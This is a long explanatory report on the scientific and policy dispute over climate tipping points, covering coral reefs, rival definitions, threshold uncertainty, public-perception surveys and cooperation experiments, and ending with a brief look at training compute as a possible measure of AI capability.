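The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggested. Passing a central estimate means that a widespread die-off has become likely, not that every reef will die, and the report also urges governments to protect the remaining reefs. The two sides disagree mainly about how similar reefs are to one another. Reefs bleach individually, and Armstrong McKay and colleagues count them as a single tipping element only because heat can bleach them at nearly the same time over distances of around 1,000 kilometres. When the parts of a system tip at many different temperatures,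 as with frozen methane deposits under the sea, the researchers class the system as a threshold-free feedback, because the total loss then grows roughly in proportion to warming.

If Mumby is right that reefs vary a lot in tolerance and that some can adapt, coral might belong in that category too. This would not change the losses so far, but it would mean that the world's reefs have no single tipping temperature and that preventing a further tenth of a degree would still save some of them. The speed of warming would also matter, since Armstrong McKay and colleagues note that corals may be able to adapt if the water warms slowly enough.

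## The dispute over whether tipping points are well defined

Part of the disagreement over coral reefs is about what counts as tipping. Robert Kopp of Rutgers University and nine colleagues, including Michael Oppenheimer, who has also worked on the burning embers, think the term "tipping point" causes this kind of trouble throughout climate research. They argue in a 2025 article that it is badly defined and a poor basis for climate targets. They also doubt that it moves people to act, which surveys and experiments can test. They accept that ice sheets and ocean currents may change drastically, and call many of these phenomena "well worth studying", but want researchers to describe them in other words.

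Timothy Lenton, who did much to bring the term into climate science, told Grist by email that the article misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to clarify what they meant, and could give readers the false impression that tipping points don't exist. Kopp told Grist that tipping points are a choice of framing and not "some inherent property of the world". Both can be right, because whether Greenland's melting would sustain itself beyond some temperature is a physical fact, but people choose whether to group it with an ocean current or the market for electric cars.

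### Abrupt, irreversible, self-amplifying

Kopp and colleagues find three traits bundled together in the term: the change is abrupt, it is irreversible, and it amplifies itself. They object that these traits often come apart. Here is how some of the standard examples fare:

| System | Abrupt on a human timescale? | Self-sustaining once under way? | Hard to reverse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets | No, the loss takes many centuries | Yes | Yes, for millennia |
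| Summer sea ice in the Arctic | No, it shrinks in step with emissions | No | No |
| AMOC | Yes, probably within decades | Yes, because a weaker current carries less salt north | Yes, for centuries |
| Coral reefs | Yes, within about ten years | Disputed | Yes, without active restoration |

Only the AMOC clearly has all three. Someone who hears that Greenland is near a tipping point may therefore expect its ice sheet to collapse suddenly, when the concern is a slow loss that nobody can stop.

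The two sides agree about the physics of sea ice. Kopp and colleagues say its loss doesn't seem to be self-amplifying, because the ice has declined in proportion to the warming influence on it. Armstrong McKay and colleagues, who include Lenton, took it off their list for much the same reason.

Abruptness is harder to define because it depends on what the change is compared with. *Appendix 1 glossary* (Abrams, Lenton and colleagues, 2023) defines an abrupt change as one faster than the factors forcing it. By that definition, Greenland's current ice loss isn't abrupt, since greenhouse gases are rising much faster than the ice sheet can respond. But the same loss is very fast compared with the time an ice sheet takes to grow.

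Lenton and many of his co-authors have since changed the list of traits. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) requires self-reinforcing feedback, threshold behaviour and persistence. The feedback must be strong enough to keep the change going by itself. Threshold behaviour means a small further push produces a large response, however long the response takes. Persistence means the system doesn't return to its earlier state by itself when the push weakens, although people may be able to restore it. For example, a lake that fertiliser has turned green usually stays green until people cut the fertiliser far below the level that caused the change.

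This answers the objection about ice sheets fairly well, because they meet all three requirements even if they collapse slowly. Abrams and colleagues also suggest asking how strongly a system shows each property, rather than whether it counts as a tipping point. They say summer sea ice has a feedback but perhaps no threshold or persistence. Kopp and colleagues had asked researchers to name the traits separately, so the two sides now agree more closely on this point.

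But the people who want to keep the word "tipping" don't agree on how to define it. In the manuscript *To tip or not to tip*, Börner and Dijkstra of Utrecht University object to irreversibility as a criterion because a system with no threshold can seem irreversible. For example, if a cook turns the heat under a heavy pot up and then down again, the pot is hotter on the way down than it was at the same setting on the way up. This happens because the pot responds slowly, not because it has tipped. Börner and Dijkstra also point out that the IPCC's definition includes the phrase "often abruptly and/or irreversibly", so it requires neither trait.

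Abrams and colleagues define tipping as a persistent, nonlinear transition driven by a self-amplifying feedback. "Persistent" means that the system settles into a new pattern and stays there for at least as long as the transition took. Suppose an ice cover stays nearly complete up to 2°C of warming, mostly disappears by 2.2°C because of a feedback, and grows back as soon as the temperature falls. It can tip under Börner and Dijkstra's definition, but not under that of Abrams and colleagues, because the loss doesn't outlast its cause. The complaint that the term is poorly defined was still partly true in 2026, although the remaining differences are narrower than before.

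### Whether there is a single threshold

A more fundamental complaint is that the word "point" suggests a single critical value of the driver, even if nobody knows what it is. Kopp and colleagues distinguish two kinds of uncertainty here. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more research can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the system itself.

If the AMOC has a fixed threshold that scientists don't know, ten copies of the Earth with the same emissions would all have the same outcome. If chance plays a part, the circulation would collapse on some and survive on others, as happened in the NASA model, where it collapsed in two of ten runs. In such a system no temperature separates safety from collapse, so even much better evidence can't reveal an exact threshold.

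Abrams and colleagues answer critics of single thresholds by saying that most systems have tipping "surfaces", where the threshold depends on several conditions at once. The Amazon forest's stability depends at least on temperature, rainfall, the length and severity of the dry season, and how much forest people have cleared. The forest might survive losing half its trees under some combinations of conditions but collapse after losing a fifth under others. "The Amazon tips at 40% deforestation" is therefore wrong as a general statement, but each set of conditions still has a threshold.

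That is a good answer to the charge of oversimplification, and it is useful in practice. If warming lowers the amount of clearing that the forest can withstand, a government can partly compensate by protecting more forest. But this answer doesn't explain the NASA runs, which had the same conditions and would have reached the same surface. Abrams and colleagues also go back to treating the threshold as a single temperature when they list a "~4 °C warming threshold" as the evidence of threshold behaviour in the AMOC.

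Noise-induced tipping, which Börner and Dijkstra include in their account, is a better explanation. Random weather disturbs ten identical oceans differently, so some may cross the boundary between the two stable states while others don't. That boundary is sharp, but it is a threshold in the ocean's state rather than in global temperature.

Kopp and colleagues accept nearly all of this. They write that the NASA result fits an AMOC with more than one stable state, and that it conflicts only with a critical threshold defined by the driver. Their objection here is about how the ocean behaves, at least in some models, so a new label or definition can't remove it. It also changes what a risk curve means. The smooth curve in the theory section would become a single step if scientists knew the threshold, but in a system where chance matters, some of the slope would remain even with perfect knowledge.

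The speed at which the driver changes causes a similar problem. In the climate model that Börner and Dijkstra examine, the AMOC collapses when carbon dioxide rises by 2.5 parts per million a year, but not when it rises by 0.5. They therefore propose to identify tipping by what happens to the system, without locating a threshold first. They fit a linear model, in which twice the push produces twice the response, to a run in which the AMOC weakens and recovers, and use it to predict a run with higher emissions. The linear model underestimates the weakening in that second run by more than 5 sverdrups, and the gap never closes. They count this collapse as tipping because other work traces it to the salt feedback.

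Unlike most definitions, the test gives researchers something they can check, but it depends on judgement about which linear model to use. For another set of four runs, a linear model with swings lasting decades misclassified some, while one with swings lasting centuries classified all four correctly. The test also works only in retrospect. If Greenland's ice takes 10,000 years to melt, confirming that it had tipped would take another 10,000 years of observation. Researchers can therefore use the test on simulations and past climates, but a government can't use it to work out how much further warming is safe.

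### From ocean currents to electric cars

Scientists borrowed "tipping point" from the study of society. Morton Grodzins and Thomas Schelling used the idea to explain how American neighbourhoods changed from mostly white to mostly Black once the non-white share had passed some level. Malcolm Gladwell's bestseller *The Tipping Point* made the phrase popular in 2000, and climate scientists adopted it a few years later. More than 2,200 papers now use it. Kopp and colleagues sort the uses into four groups:

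- changes in the climate or in ecosystems, such as the collapse of the AMOC
- harmful changes in society, such as mass migration or political radicalisation
- helpful changes in society, such as the spread of electric cars or plant-based diets
- limits to adaptation, such as a sea level higher than a sea wall can hold back, or the collapse of an insurance market

The last group doesn't have to involve abrupt or irreversible change. Kopp and colleagues doubt that a concept is very informative once it covers both the Amazon and food waste. They add that researchers dispute the tipping model even for the neighbourhoods that inspired it, because it doesn't fit the data well.

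Applying the idea of tipping points to society also raises the question of who decides which changes are good. In December 2023 the head of OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, warned that pressure on fossil fuels might reach a tipping point with irreversible consequences, an outcome that campaigners against fossil fuels would have welcomed.

Lenton (2025) deliberately applies the term "tipping point" to both climate and society. *Why some tipping points may be positive for the planet* starts with someone leaning back on a chair until a small nudge makes a big difference, and argues that the rapid uptake of electric cars and solar power shows that societies can tip too. The case for a shared concept is that it directs researchers to the same questions in every field: which feedback drives the change, what evidence there is of a threshold, and how well the result would last.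 Electric cars do have such feedbacks. More cars make it worthwhile to build more chargers, which make the cars more practical, and larger production runs make batteries cheaper.

Abrams and colleagues do use their criteria to rule cases out. They exclude the spread of smartphones, for instance, because it lacked a sharp threshold. For electric cars, however, their evidence of a threshold is an S-curve, meaning that sales start slowly, accelerate and then level off. That isn't enough. Let p be the share of drivers who have an electric car, and suppose that people copy each other:

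dp/dt = r p (1 − p)

Here r is the speed of copying. This produces an S-curve from any starting share, whether 1% or 0.01%, so there is no threshold to cross. Now add a critical share c:

dp/dt = r p (1 − p)(p − c)

If c is 10%, a market that starts at 5% shrinks to nothing, and one that starts at 15% grows until everyone has an electric car. A successful market follows an S-curve in both models, so a researcher would have to look at markets that stalled or shrank to tell the models apart, just as a test of warning signals has to include systems that never tipped.

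The term's breadth is mainly a labeling problem, and each of the four groups could have its own name. Kopp and colleagues suggest "leverage points" for places where a small intervention in society has a large effect. But the claim that the same mechanism operates in all these systems is empirical, and researchers have to establish it case by case, because evidence of a threshold in an ice sheet is not evidence of one in a car market.

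### Thresholds as policy targets

Lenton and colleagues justified their 2008 list partly by a growing political demand "to define and justify binding temperature targets". Kopp and colleagues think tipping points are unsuited to this purpose. The temperature ranges for tipping points are far too wide to justify extreme measures to stay just below a particular temperature. If scientists knew that 1.50°C of lasting warming would doom the ice sheets and the coral reefs, it might make sense to go to great lengths to stop at 1.49°C, and governments might even consider spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.

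For Greenland, for example, the triangular distribution from the previous section gives a chance of about 23% that the threshold has been passed at 1.4°C, 32% at 1.5°C and 41% at 1.6°C. Warming from 1.49 to 1.50°C adds a little under one percentage point. Armstrong McKay and colleagues put their best estimates for Greenland, West Antarctica and coral reefs at 1.5°C, so the number in their title has a basis. But 1.5°C is the middle of a wide range, and nothing in the estimates suggests that the risk jumps there.

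By contrast, governments negotiated the 1.5°C limit in the Paris Agreement, largely on evidence of economic harm and out of concern for vulnerable countries. Kopp and colleagues call it a policy benchmark, meant to limit the total harm. They found many references to "the 1.5°C tipping point" in the press and in scientific papers. They also cite interviews and surveys from 2017 in which participants in the climate negotiations often confused the two kinds of limit. Manjana Milkoreit, who did that research, later helped to edit the Global Systems Institute's *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, so the concern isn't confined to opponents of the term.

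Kopp and colleagues worry that this confusion could have three effects, which they present as hypotheses to test. People who believe that 1.5°C is the edge of a cliff might support risky emergency measures to stay below it. Once the world has passed 1.5°C, they might decide that further effort is pointless. Or they might notice that nothing dramatic happened and stop believing climate scientists, as people come to ignore a weather service after false alarms. The third effect should become testable fairly soon, since warming had reached about 1.4°C by 2025.

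Wide ranges for tipping thresholds are a good reason not to treat 1.5°C as a sharp threshold, but they do little to weaken the case for urgency. A wider range often means more risk at low temperatures, because the threshold could lie below today's warming. Lenton and colleagues made a similar argument in 2019, in an article now also online as Transcend's *Climate Tipping Points*. Some economists had calculated that 3°C of warming was the best balance of costs and benefits, assuming that tipping was very improbable. If tipping is more probable than they assumed, the best limit is lower. This argument requires only a rough probability of tipping, not an exact threshold. But Lenton and colleagues conclude that warming must stay within 1.5°C and that this "requires an emergency response". That conclusion is more precise than their argument can support, and it could cause the confusion that worries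 Kopp and colleagues.

Lenton's more recent advice avoids this. Before the UN climate summit of November 2025, he said that governments should minimise the "overshoot" of 1.5°C, according to Sustainability Online's *Experts in climate ‘tipping points’ outline goals for COP30*. That makes sense if the risk grows with the height and length of the overshoot, even if nothing special happens at 1.5°C. Kopp and colleagues likewise say that every fraction of a degree matters, so the two sides hardly differ on what governments should do about emissions.

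Some researchers now prefer to talk about overshoot instead of tipping points. A University of Hamburg blog post, Climate Matters' *Is Climate Overshoot the New Tipping Points?*, lists the advantages. The limit comes from a treaty, so nobody has to prove that it exists in nature. Returning to 1.5°C is also always better than staying above it, which leaves less room for fatalism. According to the post, the phrase "tipping points" is still likely to survive because it is so well established. But talking about overshoot makes 1.5°C the reference for everything, and a listener could still mistake that number for a physical boundary.

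Kopp and colleagues add a practical test, which is whether knowing that a particular threshold is close would change what anyone does. It would for coastal planners, some of whom already allow for a rapid collapse of ice sheets when they decide how high to build. For most other tipping elements, the only proposals besides faster emission cuts are forms of geoengineering. Even for ice, planners also need to know how fast the sea would rise. Several metres over many centuries would leave people time to move or build defences, but the same rise within one or two centuries might not. Advocates of a global policy on tipping points report that the subject has so far had only a limited effect on policy making, despite growing attention in IPCC reports (Global Tipping Points, *3.4.5 Final remarks*, 2023).

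### Storylines, and the difference between low and unknown

The IPCC took a middle position in its 2021 report on the physical science. It kept and defined the term "tipping point", but Kopp and colleagues observe that it often discussed tipping points together with abrupt change, irreversibility and "surprises". It could therefore describe ice-sheet loss as irreversible without also calling it sudden.

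For the most severe outcomes, the report used storylines, which describe how an event could unfold and what would follow from it, without estimating its probability. The IPCC developed one in detail for a rapid loss of ice sheets, and sketched others for greater-than-expected warming from carbon dioxide and for a large volcanic eruption. A coastal engineer can use the ice-sheet storyline to check whether a harbour would cope, even if glaciologists can't agree on how likely the loss is.

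The report called these "low-likelihood, high-impact outcomes", but its definition also included outcomes whose probability is "not well known". Kopp and colleagues want the IPCC to separate the two. A large volcanic eruption has a low likelihood in any given year, which geologists can estimate because there have been many such eruptions. They can't estimate the likelihood of a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet under human-caused warming in the same way, so the collapse is an unknown-likelihood, high-impact outcome.

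The distinction can change a decision. Suppose a sea wall costs 5 units and would prevent 100 units of damage if the ice collapsed. If the chance of collapse is known to be 1%, the wall prevents 1 unit of damage on average and isn't worth building on those grounds. If scientists can say only that the chance is between 1 and 50%, the average could be anywhere from 1 to 50 units. The wall is worth building at any probability above 5%, so the decision depends on whether scientists can rule out a chance that high. An official who reads "low likelihood" would probably make the first calculation when the evidence supports only the second.

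Kopp and colleagues also warn against relying on comparisons of climate models to write these storylines. If the models simulate an event badly, their agreement that it won't happen is weak evidence. The AMOC is an example, since most models probably make it too stable. Researchers would also have to use past climates, physical reasoning and expert judgement. For the general public, Kopp and colleagues suggest the term "potential surprises", from an official US climate assessment.

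But a storyline gives no probability, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend on this danger and how much on others. Readers may dismiss it as speculation, or remember only the vivid details. It also can't be drawn on a burning-ember diagram, because the panel has to choose a temperature for each change of colour. In the same cycle of reports that used a storyline without estimating its likelihood, the IPCC did choose temperatures for large-scale singular events, though with low confidence in the step to very high risk.

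The IPCC is now working on its Seventh Assessment Report. The outline that governments approved in early 2025 gives the physical-science volume a chapter on abrupt changes, low-likelihood high-impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points. The term therefore stays, again alongside related ideas, and so does the "low-likelihood" wording, which Kopp and colleagues wanted to split into low and unknown likelihood. The report's authors could still make that distinction in the text, since an outline doesn't fix definitions. Börner and Dijkstra see the new cycle as an opportunity to revise the definition of tipping. To do that, the report's authors will have to decide whether a change that reverses when the planet cools can count as tipping, because existing definitions differ on this.

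## Surveys and experiments: how people respond to risk charts and thresholds

Researchers who warn of tipping points generally hope the warning will create urgency, while critics fear it will make people feel helpless. Only a few studies have tested these predictions.

### A tipping point or a straight line

The most direct test is an online experiment that Formanski and colleagues ran in German in the summer of 2020. They randomly assigned 381 people to four groups. The first group read that unchanged emissions would bring steady warming, and watched a straight line climb across a graph. The second read that warming would pass thresholds and set off abrupt changes, and watched a line curve upwards. The third read general facts about climate change without a forecast, and the fourth read nothing.

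The second group took in the message. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated the likelihood of abrupt changes at 5.57 on average, against 4.81 in the straight-line group and 4.79 in the group that had read nothing. But they didn't consider climate change any riskier or more catastrophic than the other groups did, and they felt just as able to do something about it. The data on overall risk were about 80 times more likely if there was no effect than if there was the effect the researchers had been looking for.

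They also offered everyone the chance to win a €50 voucher and to donate part of it to an environmental organisation. People who had seen either forecast gave about €7 more than those who had read nothing, and the shape of the line made no difference. It's not clear that the graphs caused the increase, because the group that had read only general facts didn't differ significantly from any of the others.

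Two problems limit what these results show. The participants were already very worried, so a message could not worry them much more. The question about control was also odd, because it asked how much control people would have over climate change if they did *not* cut emissions, and someone who firmly believes in cutting emissions could reasonably answer "none". The efficacy questions are a better test of fatalism. They asked whether a person's own actions help and whether people can prevent the harm together, and the group that read about tipping points was no more pessimistic than the other participants. This is decent evidence that one short text about tipping points doesn't make people give up, at least if they are already concerned.

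Kopp and colleagues call this experiment equivocal and rely more on general findings from social science. People tend to act in advance on threats that seem fairly certain and close to them in space and time, and a tipping point usually seems neither. Governments often change policy after a visible crisis, such as a flood or a heatwave, but few people would notice an ice sheet passing its threshold. These are plausible reasons to expect little from tipping-point warnings, but they don't show that the warnings do harm.

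### What the British public had heard of

In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) asked 1,773 people chosen to represent the British public which of ten possible tipping points they had heard of. About a quarter had heard of none. The best known were the loss of Arctic sea ice (58.3%), dieback of the Amazon rainforest (54.1%) and the loss of Greenland's ice (49.5%). Only 19.6% had heard of a slowdown of the AMOC.

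These figures probably overstate what people knew. Someone who had seen news footage of melting sea ice could tick that box without having heard that sea ice might have a threshold. Sea ice was the best-known item, but researchers have since largely stopped counting it as a tipping point, at least in summer. After reading a short description of each impact, respondents were least likely to pick AMOC collapse as a serious threat, although it would cool their region.

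The survey also asked how effectively humanity would respond:

| | Climate change in general | Tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| Fairly to extremely effectively | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| Fairly to extremely ineffectively | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| Don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

Kopp and colleagues cite the greater doubt about tipping points as evidence against the term. The first row shows a drop of almost nine points, but a rise in "don't know" answers accounts for most of it, and the share who expected an ineffective response rose by only about three points. The difference seems to reflect uncertainty about tipping points more than resignation to them. Bellamy also found majority support for all six responses he asked about, from 82.8% for energy efficiency to 56.2% for solar geoengineering (reflecting sunlight to cool the planet). Everyone in the survey read about tipping points, so it can't show whether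 reading about them changed that support.

Worldview mattered a good deal. People who favour equality over social hierarchy were more likely to expect tipping and to see it as a serious threat, while those who favour hierarchy and individual self-reliance were less likely to. Global Tipping Points (2023) takes this to mean that information about tipping points raises concern mainly among egalitarians. Bellamy's survey can't establish that either, because he didn't measure people's views both before and after they received the information. The egalitarians may have been more worried to begin with, as they are about nuclear waste and air pollution.

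Older studies reviewed by Bellamy had mixed results. Concern about climate change rose among 404 people who went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which the AMOC shuts down, but they came away thinking abrupt change was less likely and further off. A survey of 287 people at the University of East Anglia found a strongly fatalistic story of helplessness and collapse. A disaster film and a paragraph of text are very different messages, so they are unlikely to have the same effect.

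### Negotiators and the 1.5°C limit

Manjana Milkoreit found that climate treaty negotiators confused tipping points with agreed temperature limits. Her analysis of their beliefs also found that they tended to neglect scientific knowledge, especially about the possibility of tipping points, and to give far too little weight to the distant future.

A negotiator who thinks 1.5°C is a natural threshold has a false belief, whereas a member of the public who has never heard of the AMOC only lacks knowledge of it.

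Officials may also resist numbers that they understand. *COP21 climate negotiators' responses to climate model forecasts* reports an experiment at the 2015 Paris conference with 217 people from more than 100 countries. More than half were negotiators, including eight heads of delegations. The researchers asked each person how much warming they expected by 2100, then showed them what climate models projected. The officials revised their estimates towards the projections, but gave the projections less weight than their own earlier estimates. Those who saw the results of individual models as well as the overall range revised their estimates further. Showing where a range comes from may therefore make it more convincing. This is relevant to ember diagrams because their published colours do not show the individual judgements behind them.

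### Words, numbers and colours

The IPCC assigns probability ranges to certain terms. "Very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, and "unlikely" means at most 33%. David Budescu and colleagues have tested for years whether readers interpret the terms that way. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), they gave sentences from IPCC reports to volunteers in 24 countries and 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. Readers consistently gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the researchers put the numerical range beside the term, the answers moved closer to the official meaning.

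This error makes a near-certain harm seem less likely than it is and a remote one seem more likely, so readers of a report that contains both will miss much of the difference between them.

There seems to be no published test of whether people can read a burning-ember diagram correctly. Mahony and Hulme interviewed scientists who worked on the embers, not readers. We therefore don't know how many readers think that yellow means safe, take the edge of the red for a threshold, or mistake a long colour transition for a slow process. The research on probability words gives some reason to worry, because an ember also relies on a code that its makers defined and its readers have to guess or look up. But Budescu's results probably don't apply directly, because his readers were interpreting probabilities, while a colour on an ember combines severity, evidence and the limits of adaptation.

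### Paying to stay clear of a shared loss

The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg used a ten-player game to study whether people will pay to avoid a threshold, which is a separate question from whether they understand it. The game was first described in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012). Barrett and Dannenberg didn't mention the climate to the students who played it.

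Each of the ten players starts with €11 and can buy up to 20 poker chips for a common pot. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every player receives €0.05 for each chip in the pot, no matter who bought it. If the pot falls short of a threshold, every player loses €15. Players also have €20 that they can't spend on chips, so nobody ends up in debt. The chips stand for cuts in emissions, the €0.05 for the benefit of slowing gradual climate change, and the €15 for a catastrophe.

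Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 chips. If each player buys 15, each spends €6, keeps €5, receives €7.50 from the pot and ends up with €12.50. If the pot falls short, each player loses €15. That leaves them €4 down if nobody buys any chips, and with nothing if they all buy only the ten cheap ones. A player who expects the others to buy 15 could save €5 by leaving out the expensive chips, but would then lose the €15. Each player does best to buy 15 if the others do, so they only have to trust each other to do what is in everyone's interest.

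If the threshold could instead be any number from 100 to 200, with equal chances, each chip added within that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. A chip that costs €1 is then worth only €0.20 to its buyer, €0.15 from the lower risk and €0.05 from the pot. It is worth €2 to all ten players together, so the group would do best to buy all 200 chips, but each player would rather leave the expensive ones to the others.

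Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students play one version each, in 40 groups. Before paying, the players proposed a nonbinding target for the group and made nonbinding pledges of their own. With a known threshold, eight of ten groups avoided the loss, and in each of the two that failed, a single player had paid much less than pledged. When the threshold was known but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups succeeded. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the average group bought only 77 chips, too few to have any chance of avoiding the loss. One of the ten groups reached the range, and it still faced a 93% chance of catastrophe.

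Players who didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the other groups, 166 chips on average against 152, but contributed about half as much. When players knew the threshold, 98% contributed at least what they had pledged, whereas 82% contributed less than their pledge when they didn't know it.

### How narrow the range has to be

In a follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, asked how far scientists would have to narrow the range before cooperation returned. The arithmetic of a single chip gives a prediction. If the range is R chips wide, one more chip inside it lowers the expected loss by €15/R. Buying a €1 chip pays for the buyer if

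0.05 + 15/R ≥ 1

which holds when R is no more than about 15.8. They added three new ranges, with 100 students in each, to two of the earlier versions:

| Threshold | Value to the buyer of one more chip within the range | Average number of chips per group | Outcome in ten groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Decisive if the others do their part | 150.9 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145–155 | €1.55 | 153.5 | Four were certain to avoid it, six had a 30–80% chance |
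| 140–160 | €0.80 | 117.4 | All were certain to lose |
| 135–165 | €0.55 | 112.9 | All were certain to lose |
| 100–200 | €0.20 | 77.2 | Nine were certain to lose, one had a 7% chance of escape |

Groups cooperated when the threshold could be anywhere from 145 to 155 chips, but cooperation broke down when the range widened to 140–160. In the 140–160 game, the most generous group bought 139 chips, one short of the lowest possible threshold.

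Players in that game are tempted to buy fewer chips than the group needs to be safe. Suppose everyone is about to buy 16 chips, which would make the group completely safe. A player who drops the six expensive ones saves €6 but gives up €0.30 from the pot. The pot also falls to 154, which creates a 30% chance of losing €15, or €4.50 on average. The player still gains €1.20 on average. If all ten players do the same, the pot falls to 100 and they all lose €15 for certain.

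Players outside the dividing line were less selfish than this arithmetic predicts. On average they bought between 8 and 12 chips each, rather than none. Most of those chips were the cheap ones, though, and buying them didn't save the players. An uncertain threshold still seems better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* cites experiments in which players contributed more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

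The collapse is also less universal than these two papers suggest. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell had 750 people play in groups of five over ten rounds, so players could see and respond to each other's contributions. Each player started with 40 tokens and would lose 90% of what remained if the group missed the threshold. When groups knew the threshold was 100 tokens, half of their combined starting total, all of them reached it. When groups knew only that it lay between 50 and 150, 80% of them still contributed at least 100, and total contributions didn't differ significantly from those of groups that knew the exact threshold.

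With the harder target of 150 tokens, 64% of the groups that knew the target reached it, compared with 28% of those that knew only that it lay between 100 and 200. Uncertainty again lowered the success rate, but this time more than a third of the groups that knew the exact target also failed. Knowing exactly where a danger threshold lies may not be enough when staying below it is expensive.

Hurlstone and colleagues also tested a warning closer to what climate scientists hope to provide. Halfway through, they told some groups that the threshold was nearer than expected, at 135–165 or 145–155 tokens instead of 50–150. Contributions rose sharply, but the warning came too late for many groups to catch up. Only 28% and 36% of these groups, respectively, reached 150 tokens, which was not a significant improvement on groups that had faced a range of 100–200 from the start.

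### What the games can show about governments

Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that if scientists could identify the threshold for catastrophe with certainty, countries would very likely agree on a safe target and keep their promises. They think uncertainty about the threshold explains why governments endorse a limit on warming, pledge too little to meet it and may then do less than they pledged.

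The pattern looks familiar, but many other causes would produce it too. Governments face elections, fossil-fuel industries and voters who dislike higher prices. The players in the laboratory were equally rich and faced the same loss, whereas a low-lying island and an inland oil exporter have very different amounts at stake. Governments also meet every year and can respond to one another. In that respect, the ten-round game, in which uncertainty did less damage, is the better model.

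There is also no reason to carry over the figure of 15.8 chips. The dividing line is the loss divided by the net cost of an expensive chip, so it changes with the stakes. If the catastrophe had cost each player €100 instead of €15, the line would have been at about 105 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would in theory have been narrow enough for cooperation to succeed. Someone who thinks a climate catastrophe would cost every country vastly more than preventing it could use the same model to argue that cooperation should succeed despite wide uncertainty. Hurlstone and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to match tokens to real emission cuts, and they urge caution in applying their results to the Paris Agreement.

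The games show that a group can understand a danger, want to avoid it and still fail to do so. The students answered control questions, played practice rounds and watched a spinning wheel that showed the odds. They failed because the incentives were bad, and a clearer chart would not have changed those. This is why Barrett and Dannenberg recommend treaties that set their own penalties. For example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, restricts trade with countries that don't join. A country then knows exactly what it will lose by staying out, even if the location of the natural threshold is uncertain.

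### A line or a gradient

The games don't justify drawing the best estimate in red and leaving out the uncertainty, even though groups with one clear number did far better than groups with a range. The players with a clear number had been told the truth. They would have had much less reason to pay for the last few chips if they suspected that the organisers had made the threshold up. Governments would have grounds for the same suspicion, because any government with a scientific adviser can find out how wide the estimated range for Greenland is. A false line would also deepen the confusion that Milkoreit found among negotiators.

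There is little evidence that a chart-maker loses persuasive power by drawing a gradient instead of a threshold. In the German experiment, abrupt warming didn't worry people more than steady warming. However, that experiment compared two lines of temperature over time, and nobody has yet shown one group of readers an ember and another a threshold for the same risk. A useful trial would ask both groups whether 1.4°C is safe, whether it is too late to act at 1.6°C, and how likely they think a collapse is at each temperature. The first two questions would detect fatalism and the false belief that risk jumps at the threshold, and the third would show whether readers had understood the colours.

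Until someone runs that trial, the gradient is the better choice for showing the risk itself. Numbers beside the colours should help, as they do beside the IPCC's probability words. If the gradient is blurred partly because nobody knows where a sharp threshold lies, a note should explain this, both for accuracy and because players who knew of an uncertain threshold paid more than players who had no threshold. A line is still useful for marking a limit that governments have agreed to keep, provided the label makes clear that they chose it. Governments can attach penalties to crossing that line, but not to crossing a threshold whose position nobody knows.

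## Measurements of AI capability: is there a counterpart to global temperature?

The embers for the five reasons for concern share one vertical axis, the rise in global average surface temperature. A similar chart for AI would need a measure of capability in place of temperature. Several organisations publish such measures, but each lacks at least one of the properties that make temperature useful.

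### What temperature offers

The world has one average temperature at any given time, and scientists largely agree on how to measure it. They use two versions, one that includes the temperature of the water at the sea surface and one that includes the temperature of the air above it. The version with air temperature warms faster in climate models, but observations don't establish which warms faster in reality, so the IPCC treats the two as roughly equivalent, with an uncertainty of about 0.1°C for the warming so far. That uncertainty is small compared with the upper transitions on the embers, which all span at least half a degree.

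Temperature also connects studies of impacts to emissions, which governments can limit. Warming rises roughly in proportion to all the carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. The IPCC's 2021 report put the rate at about 0.45°C for every 1,000 billion tonnes, so a government that wants to keep warming below some level can work out roughly how much more the world can emit.

Global temperature is still an imperfect axis, and not only because it hides the speed of warming. Damage depends on local heat, rainfall and sea level, so researchers must translate the global figure into local ones, which adds uncertainty, as Marbaix and colleagues point out. For ocean risks, the IPCC multiplies the warming of the sea surface by a fixed factor of 1.44 to get global warming. Twentieth-century observations suggest a factor of about 1.25, and model estimates run up to roughly 1.5. If a marine harm begins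 when the sea surface has warmed by 1°C, the chart shows it beginning at 1.44°C of global warming, whereas the observed ratio would put it at 1.25°C. An error of 0.2°C is tolerable, but the conversion works only because the sea surface and the planet as a whole warm together.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer's computers carry out to train a model. For the usual kind of language model, a common approximation is

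C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations.

Of all the candidates, compute is the easiest to control. Large training runs need many specialised chips, which governments can count and restrict. The EU's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Compute also has a proper unit, so "twice as much" has an exact meaning.

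Compute is more like emissions than temperature. It is an input, and its relation to what a model can do keeps changing. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl report in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the best models' scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering over 100 fields, rose from about 5% at the start of 2025 to about 25% by that autumn. They attribute gains like this largely to better methods rather than larger training runs.

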